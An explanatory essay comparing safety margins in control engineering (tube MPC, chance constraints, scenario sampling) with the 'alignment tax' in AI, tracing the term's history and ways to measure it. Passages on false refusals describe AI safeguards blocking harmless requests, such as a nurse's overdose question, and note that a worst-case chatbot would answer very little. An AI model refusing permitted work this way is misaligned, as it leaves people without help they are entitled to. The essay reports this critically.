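# How much capability strict safety constraints cost, and who decides to pay it

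## Constraints, safety margins and the alignment tax

A safety constraint is a limit that a system's state or actions must stay within. For example, a delivery robot must not touch a wall, and a chatbot must not explain how to make a nerve agent. Nobody can predict a machine's surroundings exactly, so a system that must never break its constraint has to keep a margin, which reduces its speed, output or usefulness. Control engineers, who design the rules machines use to steer themselves, have spent decades working out how large that margin should be. AI researchers later encountered a similar problem and called the resulting loss the alignment tax.

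A robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second on a floor whose grip nobody has measured. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is between 0.2 (wet) and 0.6 (dry). If its plan uses the middle value, 0.4, and it brakes 0.51 metres out to stop exactly at the wall, it stops 17 centimetres short on a dry floor. On a wet floor it needs 1.02 metres, so it hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second. To be safe on every floor in the range, it has to brake 1.02 metres out, so its plan, which still uses 0.4, ends 0.51 metres short of the wall.

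That half-metre is the safety margin, the distance between the planned behaviour and the constraint. Engineers call adding this margin constraint tightening, because the robot now plans as if the wall were half a metre nearer. The margin is meant to absorb the disturbance, which is anything the controller did not predict that pushes the system off its planned course (here, a floor more slippery than 0.4). A nominal controller plans as if there were no disturbance, and so keeps no margin.

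Conservatism is the performance given up for protection, and some of it is avoidable. If the robot brakes at full force from 1.02 metres on a dry floor, it stops 68 centimetres short of the wall, which is a problem if it has to fetch a box from a shelf there. A robot that checks its speed as it goes can avoid this gap. It eases off the brakes on a dry floor and rolls up to the wall, always slowly enough to stop in time if the remaining floor is wet. But it still has to start slowing at 1.02 metres, since the next patch may be wet, so it arrives about a third of a second later than a robot that knew the whole floor was dry. That delay is the necessary part of the conservatism, because no method with the same guarantee can avoid it.

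A robot's controller has to look ahead and brake early, because an action can make a safety violation unavoidable before the violation occurs. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching stopped traffic at speed. Accelerating for another moment causes no immediate collision, but it can leave the car unable to brake in time.

Model predictive control (MPC) does this literally. Every tenth of a second, say, the robot measures its position and speed. It then uses a model of its own motion to search for the sequence of motor and brake commands over the next few seconds that best achieves its objective without breaking a constraint. It carries out the first command, discards the rest and plans again from its new state. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, names the process industries as the largest user and attributes much of MPC's appeal to sparing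 engineers from working out in advance a rule for every state the plant might ever be in. Constant replanning corrects errors, but a plan that runs right up to the limit leaves no room for correction. Tube MPC restores that room by planning a path that assumes no disturbances and keeping the real system inside a bounded region, the tube, around it.

### Three strengths of protection

The next state is usually written x⁺ = f(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u the controller's input and w the disturbance. The safety a designer can promise depends on what they know about w. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts the possible promises into three levels.

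The strongest guarantee is a hard guarantee, a proof that the constraint holds for every disturbance in a stated set. The constraint can be written as c(x, u, w) ≤ 0, where c might be how far the robot has gone past the wall, and it has to hold at every time step for every w in a set W. The proof assumes that f describes the machine and that every disturbance the machine will meet lies in W, which has to be bounded. If spilled oil lowers the grip to 0.1, the robot hits the wall even though the proof is still correct. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in how the designer has set up the problem.

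A chance constraint asks for less: Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the violation rate, the probability of breaking the constraint that the designer permits. With ε = 0.01 the robot may overrun one time in a hundred; with ε = 0 the hard constraint returns. Designers accept this partly because it buys a smaller margin, since the rarest floors no longer dictate the plan. Sometimes they have no choice. Mayne points out that when the disturbance follows a distribution with no upper bound, such as a bell curve, no controller can keep the state within its limits with certainty, so the engineer has to soften the constraint to get a solvable problem at all. (Limits on the input stay hard, at least in process control. A valve cannot open further than fully open.)

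This approach requires a different assumption, and not obviously a weaker one. Instead of a set of possible disturbances, the designer needs their probability distribution, and Mayne's version also assumes that successive disturbances are drawn from it independently. A warehouse that hoses down its floor every Monday violates that assumption. The robot could stay within its one percent limit over the year and still have most of its crashes on Mondays.

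The weakest form only discourages violations. The designer lets the plan exceed the limit by some amount s and adds a penalty to the cost function that grows with s, which guarantees nothing about any particular run. The planner will break the limit whenever doing so lowers the total, penalty included, so a robot with a tight deadline and a small penalty will bump the wall. Brunke and colleagues also put at this level the methods that bound only the expected total of c over a run. A robot that stops a metre short nine times, and the tenth time needs two metres more than it has, is still well within the limit on average. Penalties require little of the designer, who needs only something to penalise, not a bounded set or a distribution. Real systems often mix the levels, with hard limits on what the motors may do and soft ones on where the machine may go.

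### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

People worried about advanced AI were discussing the tradeoff between safety and development speed before they called it an "alignment tax". *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky 2017, on the Alignment Forum) compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and computers, one careful and one taking every shortcut. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project would take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He argues mostly from analogy, noting that NASA got almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the cost per line, and that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These are decent reasons to expect a delay, but the 50 percent figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

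*Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. Christiano guessed that society had a good chance of coping if safe systems were 10 percent less efficient than unsafe ones, but probably would not cope with a tenfold gap.

Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to a talk Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, in which he credited the notion to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano's post of the slides, Rohin Shah explained it as the extra technical cost of safety. According to LessWrong's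 *Alignment Tax* page, Christiano distinguished two responses: find the will to pay the tax, or do the research that lowers it.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave language models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, a 4,600-word prompt of fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The small models typically got worse at tasks such as coding, while the large ones did about as well with the prompt as without it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models on human rankings of their answers and found small losses on public language tests. They added that even a small alignment tax gives people a reason to use the unaligned model.

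### What the tax can measure

The alignment tax is most commonly measured with benchmark scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe), where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the same model after it. The earlier model corresponds to the nominal controller, and the later model's score means little without that baseline. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares languages, explains that a model that answers badly in some language may have lost the ability in safety training or may never have had it.

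Benchmarks mostly miss false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request. For example, a model can keep its full mathematics score and still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses. *Who Pays More for Safety?* therefore measures what it calls safety cost, the usefulness lost on queries where a helpful answer would have been safe.

The alignment tax can also be measured in computation. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed asking how much more computation an aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned model's performance. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. This measure is useful because it converts a few lost points on a test into money. Leike puts the tax at 40 percent for a model that must produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but only three of the four are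 extra, so by the same definition it should be 30 percent.

Alignment work also takes staff and time. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost. He reported that the alignment steps for GPT-3 took about nine months, but only three once OpenAI had code and data to reuse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts implementation complexity as part of the tax, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits their existing training process.

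None of these converts neatly into the others, and they can move in opposite directions. The tax can even be negative. In the InstructGPT work, human judges preferred answers from an aligned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Any single figure for the alignment tax depends on the unit and baseline chosen, and is hard to use without knowing both.

### A tax that changes with capability

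All these figures describe one model at one time. In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested treating the tax as a function of how capable the technology has become. The safety tax at C is the ratio S/C, where C is the total investment in capability and S is the total investment in safety needed to avert the danger at that level. Both are measured in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months.

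Some safety problems can be solved once, and the solution is cheap to apply afterward, as with fire-resistant materials in buildings. Safety spending then stops growing, so the tax falls as capability spending rises. If the solution costs $10 million, the tax is 100 percent when capability spending is $10 million and 1 percent when it reaches $1 billion. Computer security requires continued spending because each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack. If safety spending keeps pace at a tenth of capability spending, the tax stays at 10 percent indefinitely. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to mix the two patterns, with the tax peaking and then falling to a lower level that persists. For AI, he guesses that the peak comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

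If that is right, an average can be badly misleading. A lab that sets aside 10 percent every year would set aside more than it needed in most years and could still have too little in the years that matter most. Cotton-Barratt also replaces the single line between safe and unsafe with a family of curves, one for each level of risk that people will tolerate, much like choosing ε. The curves lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. They are a way of thinking about the question, and nobody has yet measured one for AI.

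### How far the comparison with control holds

In both fields, a system must respect a limit without knowing what will happen next, and it gives something up to guard against the bad cases. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl breaks no limit at that moment. The violation comes later, when the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave, and a careful system prevents it by asking for a microwave-safe one. This precaution adds only a few words, but in other conversations the precaution is a refusal.

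False refusals are the part of the alignment tax that most resembles a safety margin, because the safeguard blocks harmless requests for being close to harmful ones. A drop in benchmark scores may not reflect a margin at all. When further training damages skills the model already had, the loss doesn't keep the model further from any limit, and a better training method might avoid it entirely.

The comparison is looser when it comes to calculation. Engineers designing a controller usually have a model f and a bounded set W. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, they state the limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack and prove safety within them. Nobody has an equation for how a person will respond to a paragraph, or a bounded set that contains everything people will type. The constraint is also hard to write down. "Do not touch the wall" is one inequality, while the dangers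 of a kitchen make a very long list. Assuming the worst doesn't solve these problems. Bajcsy and Fisac note that rigidly pessimistic models of other people already make automated systems overcautious in ordinary encounters, and a chatbot that assumed the worst conceivable user every time would answer very little.

Control engineers work with incomplete models. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac and Akametalu (2017) describe a safety controller that steps in when its computed guarantee requires it, and also when new observations lower confidence in that guarantee. They tested it on a small four-rotor aircraft that was learning to fly, using a safety analysis that treated the aircraft as a single point of mass. The aircraft never crashed, and it backed away safely from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced in flight.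 But the controller could check its model against the aircraft's measured motion many times a second, and a conversation provides no equally clear measurement to check a model against.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research should adopt formal control theory, and criticises current methods for providing evidence of safety under particular conditions without proofs that extend beyond them. For language models, Perrier suggests bounds that hold with high probability because they are more practical than absolute guarantees. That seems the right aim, but such bounds depend on a distribution of inputs, and people trying to get round a safeguard change what they type once they learn what it blocks. Most safety training today provides even less assurance. It rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, which discourages violations but puts no proven limit on how often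 they happen.

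## Computing the margin for a worst-case guarantee

An engineer who has a model of the machine and bounds on the disturbances can calculate the safety margin before the machine runs. Tube MPC bounds how far the real system can stray from its planned path, then moves the limits inward by that distance. The method is simplest for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the input and the disturbance.

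Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a wall 10 metres ahead. Every second, its controller commands a move of up to 2 metres forwards or backwards, and the robot stops before the next command. Wheel slip lengthens or shortens each move by up to half a metre.

### The procedure

*A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) sets out the whole method in a few pages. The version here uses a simpler feedback rule than the paper's.

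1. State the model and the disturbance set. The model is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how the input changes it, and w lies in a bounded set W. For the robot, x is the position, u is the move ordered, and A and B both equal 1, so x⁺ = x + u + w. The slip w is at most 0.5 in either direction, and the constraints are x ≤ 10 and |u| ≤ 2.

2. Split the state into a planned path and an error. The planned path z follows the same model with no disturbance, z⁺ = Az + Bv, where v is the planned input. The error, e = x − z, is how far the real system has strayed from the plan.

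3. Choose the feedback gain K, which sets how strongly the controller corrects the error. The real input is the planned input plus a correction, u = v + Ke. With K = −0.5, a robot that finds itself 40 centimetres too far forward moves 20 centimetres less than planned. Subtracting the planned path from the model gives e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w, which for the robot is e⁺ = 0.5e + w.

4. Bound the error. The engineer looks for a set S that the error cannot leave, so that whenever e is in S, (A + BK)e + w is also in S for every w in W. (Control theorists call this a robust positively invariant set.) For the robot, S runs from −1 to 1. An error of 1 shrinks to 0.5, and the worst slip brings it back to 1.

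5. Subtract that bound from the state and input limits. The wall at 10 metres minus an error of 1 gives z ≤ 9. The correction Ke can use up to half a metre of each move, so the plan has to keep |v| ≤ 1.5.

6. Plan inside what remains. At each step the controller runs ordinary MPC on the disturbance-free model with the tightened limits, and adds the correction to the first planned input.

The planned input v cancels out of the error equation, so the error behaves the same way whatever the plan. The engineer can therefore bound it once in advance, and the robot never has to search through possible disturbances while it is running. Raković and Mayne report that their planning problem is only marginally more complex than a nominal controller's.

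### Why the guarantee follows

The engineer chose S so that an error that starts inside S stays inside it. The real position is the planned position plus the error, so it is at most 9 + 1 = 10. The real move is the planned move plus the correction, so it is at most 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Both constraints therefore hold at every step and for every sequence of slips in W, including one chosen by an adversary.

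Suppose the robot plans to wait at 9 metres and every slip pushes it half a metre forward. It drifts to 9.5 metres, then 9.75, then 9.875, and never reaches 10. Its corrections grow towards half a metre backward, which is enough to cancel the slip.

Feedback keeps the margin this small. With K = 0 the error equation becomes e⁺ = e + w, so the slips add up and the error could reach 5 metres after ten steps. If the corridor also had a wall behind the robot, at 0 metres, the planned position for the tenth step would have to be exactly at the midpoint, and the eleventh step would have no allowed position. The real robot wouldn't have this problem, because it measures its position every second and can react, but the planner doesn't account for those reactions. Mayne warns that when a controller optimises a fixed sequence of inputs, the predicted spread of paths can grow in practice until the planning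 problem has no solution.

The robot is safe while it follows a legal plan, but the controller makes a new plan every second, and at some step no legal plan might exist. Recursive feasibility rules this out by guaranteeing that if a legal plan exists now, one will exist at the next step, whatever the disturbance.

The proof reuses the old plan. After one move the robot is within 1 metre of the next planned position, so the old plan with its first move removed is still legal. It is now one move too short. To make sure it can be extended, the engineer requires every plan to end in a terminal set, a region where some known control rule can keep the planned path inside the tightened limits forever. For the corridor robot, the terminal set can include every position up to 9 metres, because the robot can stop there. A robot with momentum needs a smaller terminal set, because it would have no room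 to brake if it reached 9 metres at 2 metres per second.

This proof depends on where the planned path is allowed to start, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot plans to be at 9 metres and slips to 9.5. If the new plan has to start at the measured position, it starts beyond its own limit of 9, and the planner reports failure although the robot is safe. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005) lets the planner choose where the planned path starts. In the corridor, it can choose any legal position within 1 metre of the real one, so it can keep 9.

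### Choosing the gain

The gain determines how the margin is divided between the state and the input. The arithmetic for the corridor robot is simple enough to repeat for several gains.

| Gain K | Largest error | Furthest planned position | Largest planned move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2 m | 8 m | 1.5 m |
| −0.5 | 1 m | 9 m | 1.5 m |
| −1 | 0.5 m | 9.5 m | 1.5 m |
| −1.5 | 1 m | 9 m | 0.5 m |

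A gain of −1 is the best of these because it cancels the whole error at the next move, leaving only the latest slip. No method can reduce the position margin below half a metre, because the slip happens after the controller has issued its command. So half of the 1-metre margin for K = −0.5 is avoidable. A gain of −1.5 overcorrects, so most of the robot's movement goes into undoing its own corrections.

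Most machines don't have such an obvious best gain. Correcting harder usually shrinks the error but leaves less of the input for the plan, and with several states and limits these effects conflict. Engineers often use the gain that would be optimal without limits, which is convenient but has no particular connection to the size of the margin. Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues (2022), in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, point out that standard tube MPC lacks a systematic way to choose K to reduce conservatism.

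Parsi and colleagues compute the feedback in advance to make the tightening as small as possible. They also make the feedback more flexible by using a separate gain for a disturbance one step old, two steps old and so on. An earlier approach optimised those gains again at every step while the machine was running, which makes the number of variables grow with the square of the planning horizon. In simulations, Parsi and colleagues' controller computed its inputs about ten times faster than that approach and worked from a larger set of starting states than standard tube MPC.

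Even an optimised margin can be large. Raković and Mayne also chose their feedback by optimisation, and tried it on a double integrator, a textbook model of a mass that a force pushes along a line. Its position had to stay below 1.85, its speed below 2 and the force within 2.4, with disturbances of up to 0.5 on both position and speed at every step. Calculating from the feedback they found gives an error of up to 0.925 in position and 1 in speed, so the plan loses half the distance between the target and each of those two limits. Corrections can use up to 0.88 of the 2.4 units of force available, or 37 percent. The disturbance in this example is unusually large compared with the limits, so these figures illustrate the method but don't indicate how much a real machine would lose.

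### Choosing the tube

A margin of 1 metre at every planned step is larger than necessary. If each plan starts from the robot's measured position, the prediction error starts at zero. The error is at most 0.5 metres after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and this limit approaches 1 metre over later steps. The engineer can use these growing limits as the margins instead.

Growing margins can let the robot move faster than a fixed margin does. At 7.5 metres, they allow a first move of the full 2 metres, since 9.5 metres plus one slip is still within the limit, though the plan then has to back away a little. With the fixed margin, the largest first move is 1.5 metres, even with the best choice of starting point for the planned path.

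*On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations* (Zanon and Gros, 2021) proves that this holds in general. It shows how to convert any legal plan under the fixed margin into a legal plan under growing margins, and that the reverse conversion can fail. In its example, an unstable system with two states, growing margins allowed a full-strength first input from one starting state and the fixed margin did not. But Zanon and Gros describe the fixed margin as only slightly more conservative, and in most cases the two controllers give identical commands. The choice therefore depends partly on convenience, because growing margins need a separate calculation for each step of the horizon, while the fixed margin needs a good approximation of the set S.

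*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fici, Wahby and colleagues, 2026) uses growing margins in simulations of a two-wheeled balancing robot. The tube follows the rule δᵢ₊₁ = 0.815δᵢ + δ₁, where δᵢ is its size i steps ahead and δ₁ is the error that one step's disturbance can cause. The corridor robot follows the same rule with 0.5 in place of 0.815. Because the error from earlier steps shrinks by only 18.5 percent per step, the balancing robot's tube grows to about 5.4 times a single step's error, compared with twice for the corridor robot. The controller plans 20 steps ahead, or a fifth of a second, by which time the tube has reached 98 percent of its final size.

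With more than one state, the shape of the tube matters as well as its size. The error in position and speed might lie inside a rectangle, for instance. A rigid tube uses the same rectangle at every step and only moves its centre. In a homothetic tube, the planner can also resize the rectangle but must keep its proportions. An elastic tube lets each side move in or out separately. In a configuration-constrained tube, the planner moves the sides while keeping track of the corners and chooses a separate input at each corner, so the engineer doesn't have to fix a single gain K in advance.

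Each extra freedom can make the tube fit more tightly, but it gives the planner more variables to optimise at every step. According to *Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2025), the main benefits of homothetic and elastic tubes are better performance and a larger set of starting states from which the controller works. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (Villanueva, Müller and Houska, 2022) proves that, under assumptions that make the methods comparable, configuration-constrained tubes are never more conservative than rigid or homothetic ones. It proves the same against elastic tubes for systems with two states. With more states, neither method allows every tube the other does, so the paper gives only numerical examples, which favour configuration-constrained tubes. These tubes can also handle uncertainty about A and B, as when a robot's load changes, in addition to disturbances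 that add to the state.

It makes sense to start with a rigid tube and measure how much of the available range its margin takes up. If it's a few percent, a more elaborate tube can't recover much.

### When the disturbance set is wrong

All of this depends on W, which the engineer has to choose. Suppose the corridor floor is more slippery than anyone measured, and the robot can slip by 0.6 metres. While waiting at its planned position of 9 metres, it slips forward by that much three times in a row. The error grows to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05 metres, and the robot passes its limit. The planner can't produce a new plan, because no legal planned position lies within 1 metre of the robot. The guarantee and the recursive feasibility therefore fail together, leaving the robot without an instruction when it is already past its limit.

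A slip of 0.6 metres won't push the error out of S if the robot was on its planned path beforehand and the next few slips are small. This makes the mistake hard to notice, because a robot with an invalid proof can run for months without touching the wall.

A larger W covers larger slips but tightens the limits on the plan. If the slip is at most b and the gain stays at −0.5, the plan has to keep z ≤ 10 − 2b and |v| ≤ 2 − b. A nominal controller plans a trip of 6 metres in three moves. A tube controller needs four moves when b = 0.5, six when b = 1 and twelve when b = 1.5. At b = 2 the controller reserves the whole range of movement for corrections, so the planned path can't move at all. Above 2 no plan exists, and a better method wouldn't help, because the motors can't counteract a steady slip of more than 2 metres per move.

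An oversized set can also rule out starting states that would have been fine. McAllister and Rawlings (2022), in *The Stochastic Robustness of Nominal and Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, studied the same equation, x⁺ = x + u + w with |u| ≤ 2, for disturbances of up to 1. The plan had to bring the state within 2 of the target in N steps. The nominal controller can find a plan from any distance up to 2 + 2N. A controller with tightened constraints must allow for the disturbance undoing half of every move, so it can find plans only up to 2 + N. With N = 5, the two distances are 12 and 7. The nominal controller still works from all of its starting states when disturbances occur, because it replans after each one. However, this example limits the state only at the end of the plan. If the state also had to avoid a wall along the way, replanning might come too late.

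Engineers can try to shrink W with data. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) compared three controllers from two difficult starting states. The controller with a conventional homothetic tube found no plan from either state. The one with a homothetic tube and a learned disturbance set stayed within the control limits from both, while the one with a rigid tube and a learned set broke a control limit from one. The successful controller needed more computing time than the conventional one, mostly to recalculate the largest expected disturbance at every step. A learned set is smaller because it leaves out disturbances for which the data contained no evidence, so the guarantee depends on the data being representative.

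Others accept that W may be wrong and soften the limits. For a balancing robot, Fici and colleagues assumed a disturbance of at most 0.075 volts on a motor input limited to 2.2 volts, and tightened the limits accordingly. They then let the planner exceed the tightened state limits at a heavy penalty, so that it would always have a plan. The robot keeps receiving instructions after an unexpected push, but the hard guarantee on the state no longer applies whenever the planner exceeds those limits.

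### Mayne's critique and the replies

In 2015 David Mayne, who helped develop tube MPC, asked whether research on robust and stochastic MPC was going in the right direction. Robust MPC guards against every disturbance in a set, while stochastic MPC works with probabilities. Mayne argued that many proposals were too complex for the process industries. A car maker can pay experts to perfect one controller and install it in every car, but chemical plants are all different. The people who maintain their controllers are mostly not control specialists, and they need to understand what the controller is doing.

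The computing load was another objection. By Mayne's account, a modest industrial problem has 150 state variables, 50 inputs and 50 limits on the state. A method that checks several thousand sampled disturbance sequences would then have to handle roughly 100,000 constraints at every step. For nonlinear systems, the planner would have to choose a whole control rule for each future step. Mayne thought this looked harder than designing a single rule in advance, the task MPC was meant to avoid.

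Mayne also noted that the process industries avoid hard limits on the state because factors missing from the model can leave the planner without a solution. He found no fully satisfactory theory of terminal conditions for stochastic MPC. He cited the control theorist Murray Wonham's 1969 warning that designing for random disturbances usually brings only marginal improvements over ignoring them, except when the disturbances are very large, in which case "the system is useless anyway".

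The complaint about computing hardly applies to the linear tube in the corridor example, because the engineer does the difficult work in advance. As an alternative, Mayne proposed extending that idea to nonlinear systems. The controller would plan with tightened limits, perhaps half the original ones, and a second, simple MPC would steer the real system back towards the plan. A large offline calculation would find how much tightening is enough. Mayne acknowledged that this offline problem is itself complex, and that checking it on a sample of disturbances gives only a probabilistic assurance. The linear method has a related weakness at industrial scale, because engineers can't reliably compute the usual terminal sets for large systems.

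Villanueva and colleagues ask whether robust MPC is worth the effort. They answer that, at least for linear systems, a computer can solve many versions efficiently. Parsi and colleagues' controller supports their answer, since it is no harder to run than a nominal one.

In stochastic MPC, Hewing (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, showed that a planner can keep recursive feasibility even when the disturbance has no upper bound. The controller checks the tightened limits against a planned state that it never resets to the measured one, so the rest of the old plan still satisfies those limits after any disturbance. It uses the measured state only in the cost function, so disturbances affect the planned path indirectly, through the inputs the controller chooses. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints*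 (2026) still builds on this scheme. Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023), in *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, found that both this scheme and the main alternative, which borrows techniques from robust MPC, have limitations in some edge cases, and combined the two in a single framework. *Ambiguity Tube MPC* (2022) offers a more coherent treatment of terminal conditions but acknowledges that it is nowhere near answering Mayne's whole list.

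In a 2019 talk, Mayne again favoured the simpler scheme, in which the controller computes the planned path without ever resetting it to the measured state, and feedback alone deals with the disturbances. The more common practice of resetting the plan at every step makes the planned path random, which complicates both the controller and the proof. Mayne conceded that resetting may give a lower cost for the disturbances that actually occur.

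McAllister and Rawlings made the comparison that Wonham's warning calls for, between nominal and stochastic controllers, and found that both have the same kind of robustness as long as the disturbances are small enough. In a simulation with two liquid tanks, the stochastic controller achieved a lower average cost but steered the liquid levels away from their targets even when there was no disturbance.

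In McAllister and Rawlings's last example, one state had a hard limit. The nominal controller planned its first step right up to that limit, so there was a 35 percent chance that a disturbance would push the system over it. The controllers with tightened constraints left a margin. From the second step on, all the controllers performed almost equally well. McAllister and Rawlings recommend tightening the constraints when a safety-critical system must respect its limits, or when disturbances are too large for feedback alone to handle.

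## Choosing how often a limit may be broken

To turn a chance constraint into a margin, the designer replaces the largest possible error with the error's 1 − ε quantile, which is the distance that the error exceeds with probability ε. At ε = 5%, the error stays below this distance 95% of the time.

### Replacing the worst case with a quantile

The corridor robot, with a gain of −0.5 and slips of up to half a metre, needs a margin of 1 metre for a hard guarantee. Its error gets close to 1 metre only after several of the largest possible slips in a row, all in the same direction. If slips are independent and uniformly distributed between half a metre back and half a metre forward, each has a variance of 1/12. Because e⁺ = 0.5e + w, the variance V of the error settles where V = V/4 + 1/12, which gives V = 1/9 and a standard deviation of a third of a metre.

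A common shortcut is to assume that the error follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The margin is then the standard deviation times a number from a standard table, such as 1.645 for ε = 5%, 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%. The one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin that works for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Violation rate ε | Exact margin | Gaussian margin | Chebyshev margin |
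|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.54 m | 0.55 m | 1.45 m |
| 1% | 0.69 m | 0.78 m | 3.32 m |
| 0.1% | 0.80 m | 1.03 m | 10.5 m |

At 5 percent, the Gaussian formula is off by about a centimetre. The formula assumes that the error has no upper bound, so at 0.1 percent it gives a margin larger than the worst-case margin of 1 metre, which covers every error the robot can make. Here the excess only wastes space, but if the error were usually small and occasionally very large, the same formula could give too small a margin. The smaller ε is, the more the margin depends on the assumed shape of the tail, where the engineer has the fewest observations.

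*Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche, 2023) describes the Chebyshev bound as coarse for most distributions. The bound is useless for this robot because it requires more than the hard guarantee does, even when the limit may be broken 5 percent of the time.

With the exact margin for ε = 0.1%, the robot can plan up to 9.20 metres instead of 9. Permitting fifty times as many violations lets it plan only 26 centimetres further. The limit on its motors still can't be broken, so its planned moves remain at most 1.5 metres.

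### Estimating the margin from samples

Engineers rarely know the distribution of an error, but they can often record or simulate errors. In the scenario approach, they sample disturbances and look for a plan that stays within the limit for every sample. For the corridor robot, this could mean measuring the error in N independent trials and using the largest error as the margin.

The number of trials depends on ε and on β, the chance the engineer will accept of being misled by a lucky sample. If a margin's true violation rate is above ε, the probability that N independent trials all stay within it is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. Keeping that probability at or below β requires

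N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With β = 0.1%, this comes to 135 trials for ε = 5%, 688 for 1% and 6,905 for 0.1%. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra trials than lowering the violation rate. At ε = 1%, cutting β from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the number only from 688 to 917.

A planner that chooses many quantities at once needs more samples, because it can fit its plan to the particular disturbances sampled. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, worked out how many are enough. With ten quantities to choose, ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, roughly 2,300 samples are enough. A controller that checks that many samples at every step is open to Mayne's objection about computing load.

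The method also tends to give a larger margin than the permitted rate requires. The largest of 688 errors will typically be about 0.80 metres, which the corridor robot's error exceeds only 0.1 percent of the time. A margin of 0.69 metres would be enough for the permitted rate of 1 percent. But the engineer doesn't know the distribution of errors, so to be 99.9 percent sure that the rate is below 1 percent, the engineer needs a procedure that usually gives a rate far below 1 percent.

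Bujarbaruah, Vallon and Borrelli (2020), in *Learning to Satisfy Unknown Constraints in Iterative MPC*, applied the same rule to a controller that repeats a ten-step task without knowing all of the task's limits. The controller estimates the limits from earlier runs and plans within that estimate. The estimate is certified under the rule after enough consecutive runs without a violation, where ε is the probability that a run contains a violation at any step. Bujarbaruah and colleagues then simulated 100 more runs for each setting and compared the average cost with that of a controller that knew the true limits.

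| Permitted rate per task | Tasks with a violation, out of 100 | Cost relative to knowing the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.93 |

With a permitted rate of 50 percent, only 4 percent of the tasks broke a limit, though the observed rates are rough because there were so few violations. The costs below 1 occur because the estimated safe region extends past the true limits in places, so the controller sometimes plans to go beyond them. In the zero-violation setting, the estimate covers only the region spanned by states that earlier runs had found safe, which explains the extra 4 percent in cost.

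Capone and colleagues see this gap between permitted and actual violations as wasted performance. Their controller records whether the limit held under different margins, fits a statistical model to these records and moves to the smallest margins that the model predicts will meet the target. In their simulations, it performed better on average than three existing methods. The approach suits limits that can be broken without serious harm while the system learns, such as the temperature range in an office, but not limits such as how close a robot can drive to a person.

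### The price of robustness

How much performance a chance constraint recovers depends heavily on how many separate uncertainties affect the limit. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) studied constraints with n uncertain coefficients, each of which can vary within a known range. Full protection assumes that all n take their worst values together. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the designer choose a number Γ between 0 and n, and the solution is certain to satisfy the constraint as long as no more than Γ coefficients differ from their expected values.

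If more than Γ coefficients deviate from their nominal values, the constraint may still hold. Bertsimas and Sim derived an upper bound on the probability that the constraint is violated when the coefficients vary independently and symmetrically. Setting Γ to about 1 + z√n brings that bound down to ε, where n is the number of uncertain coefficients and z is the same multiplier as in the Gaussian margin (2.326 for ε = 1 percent).

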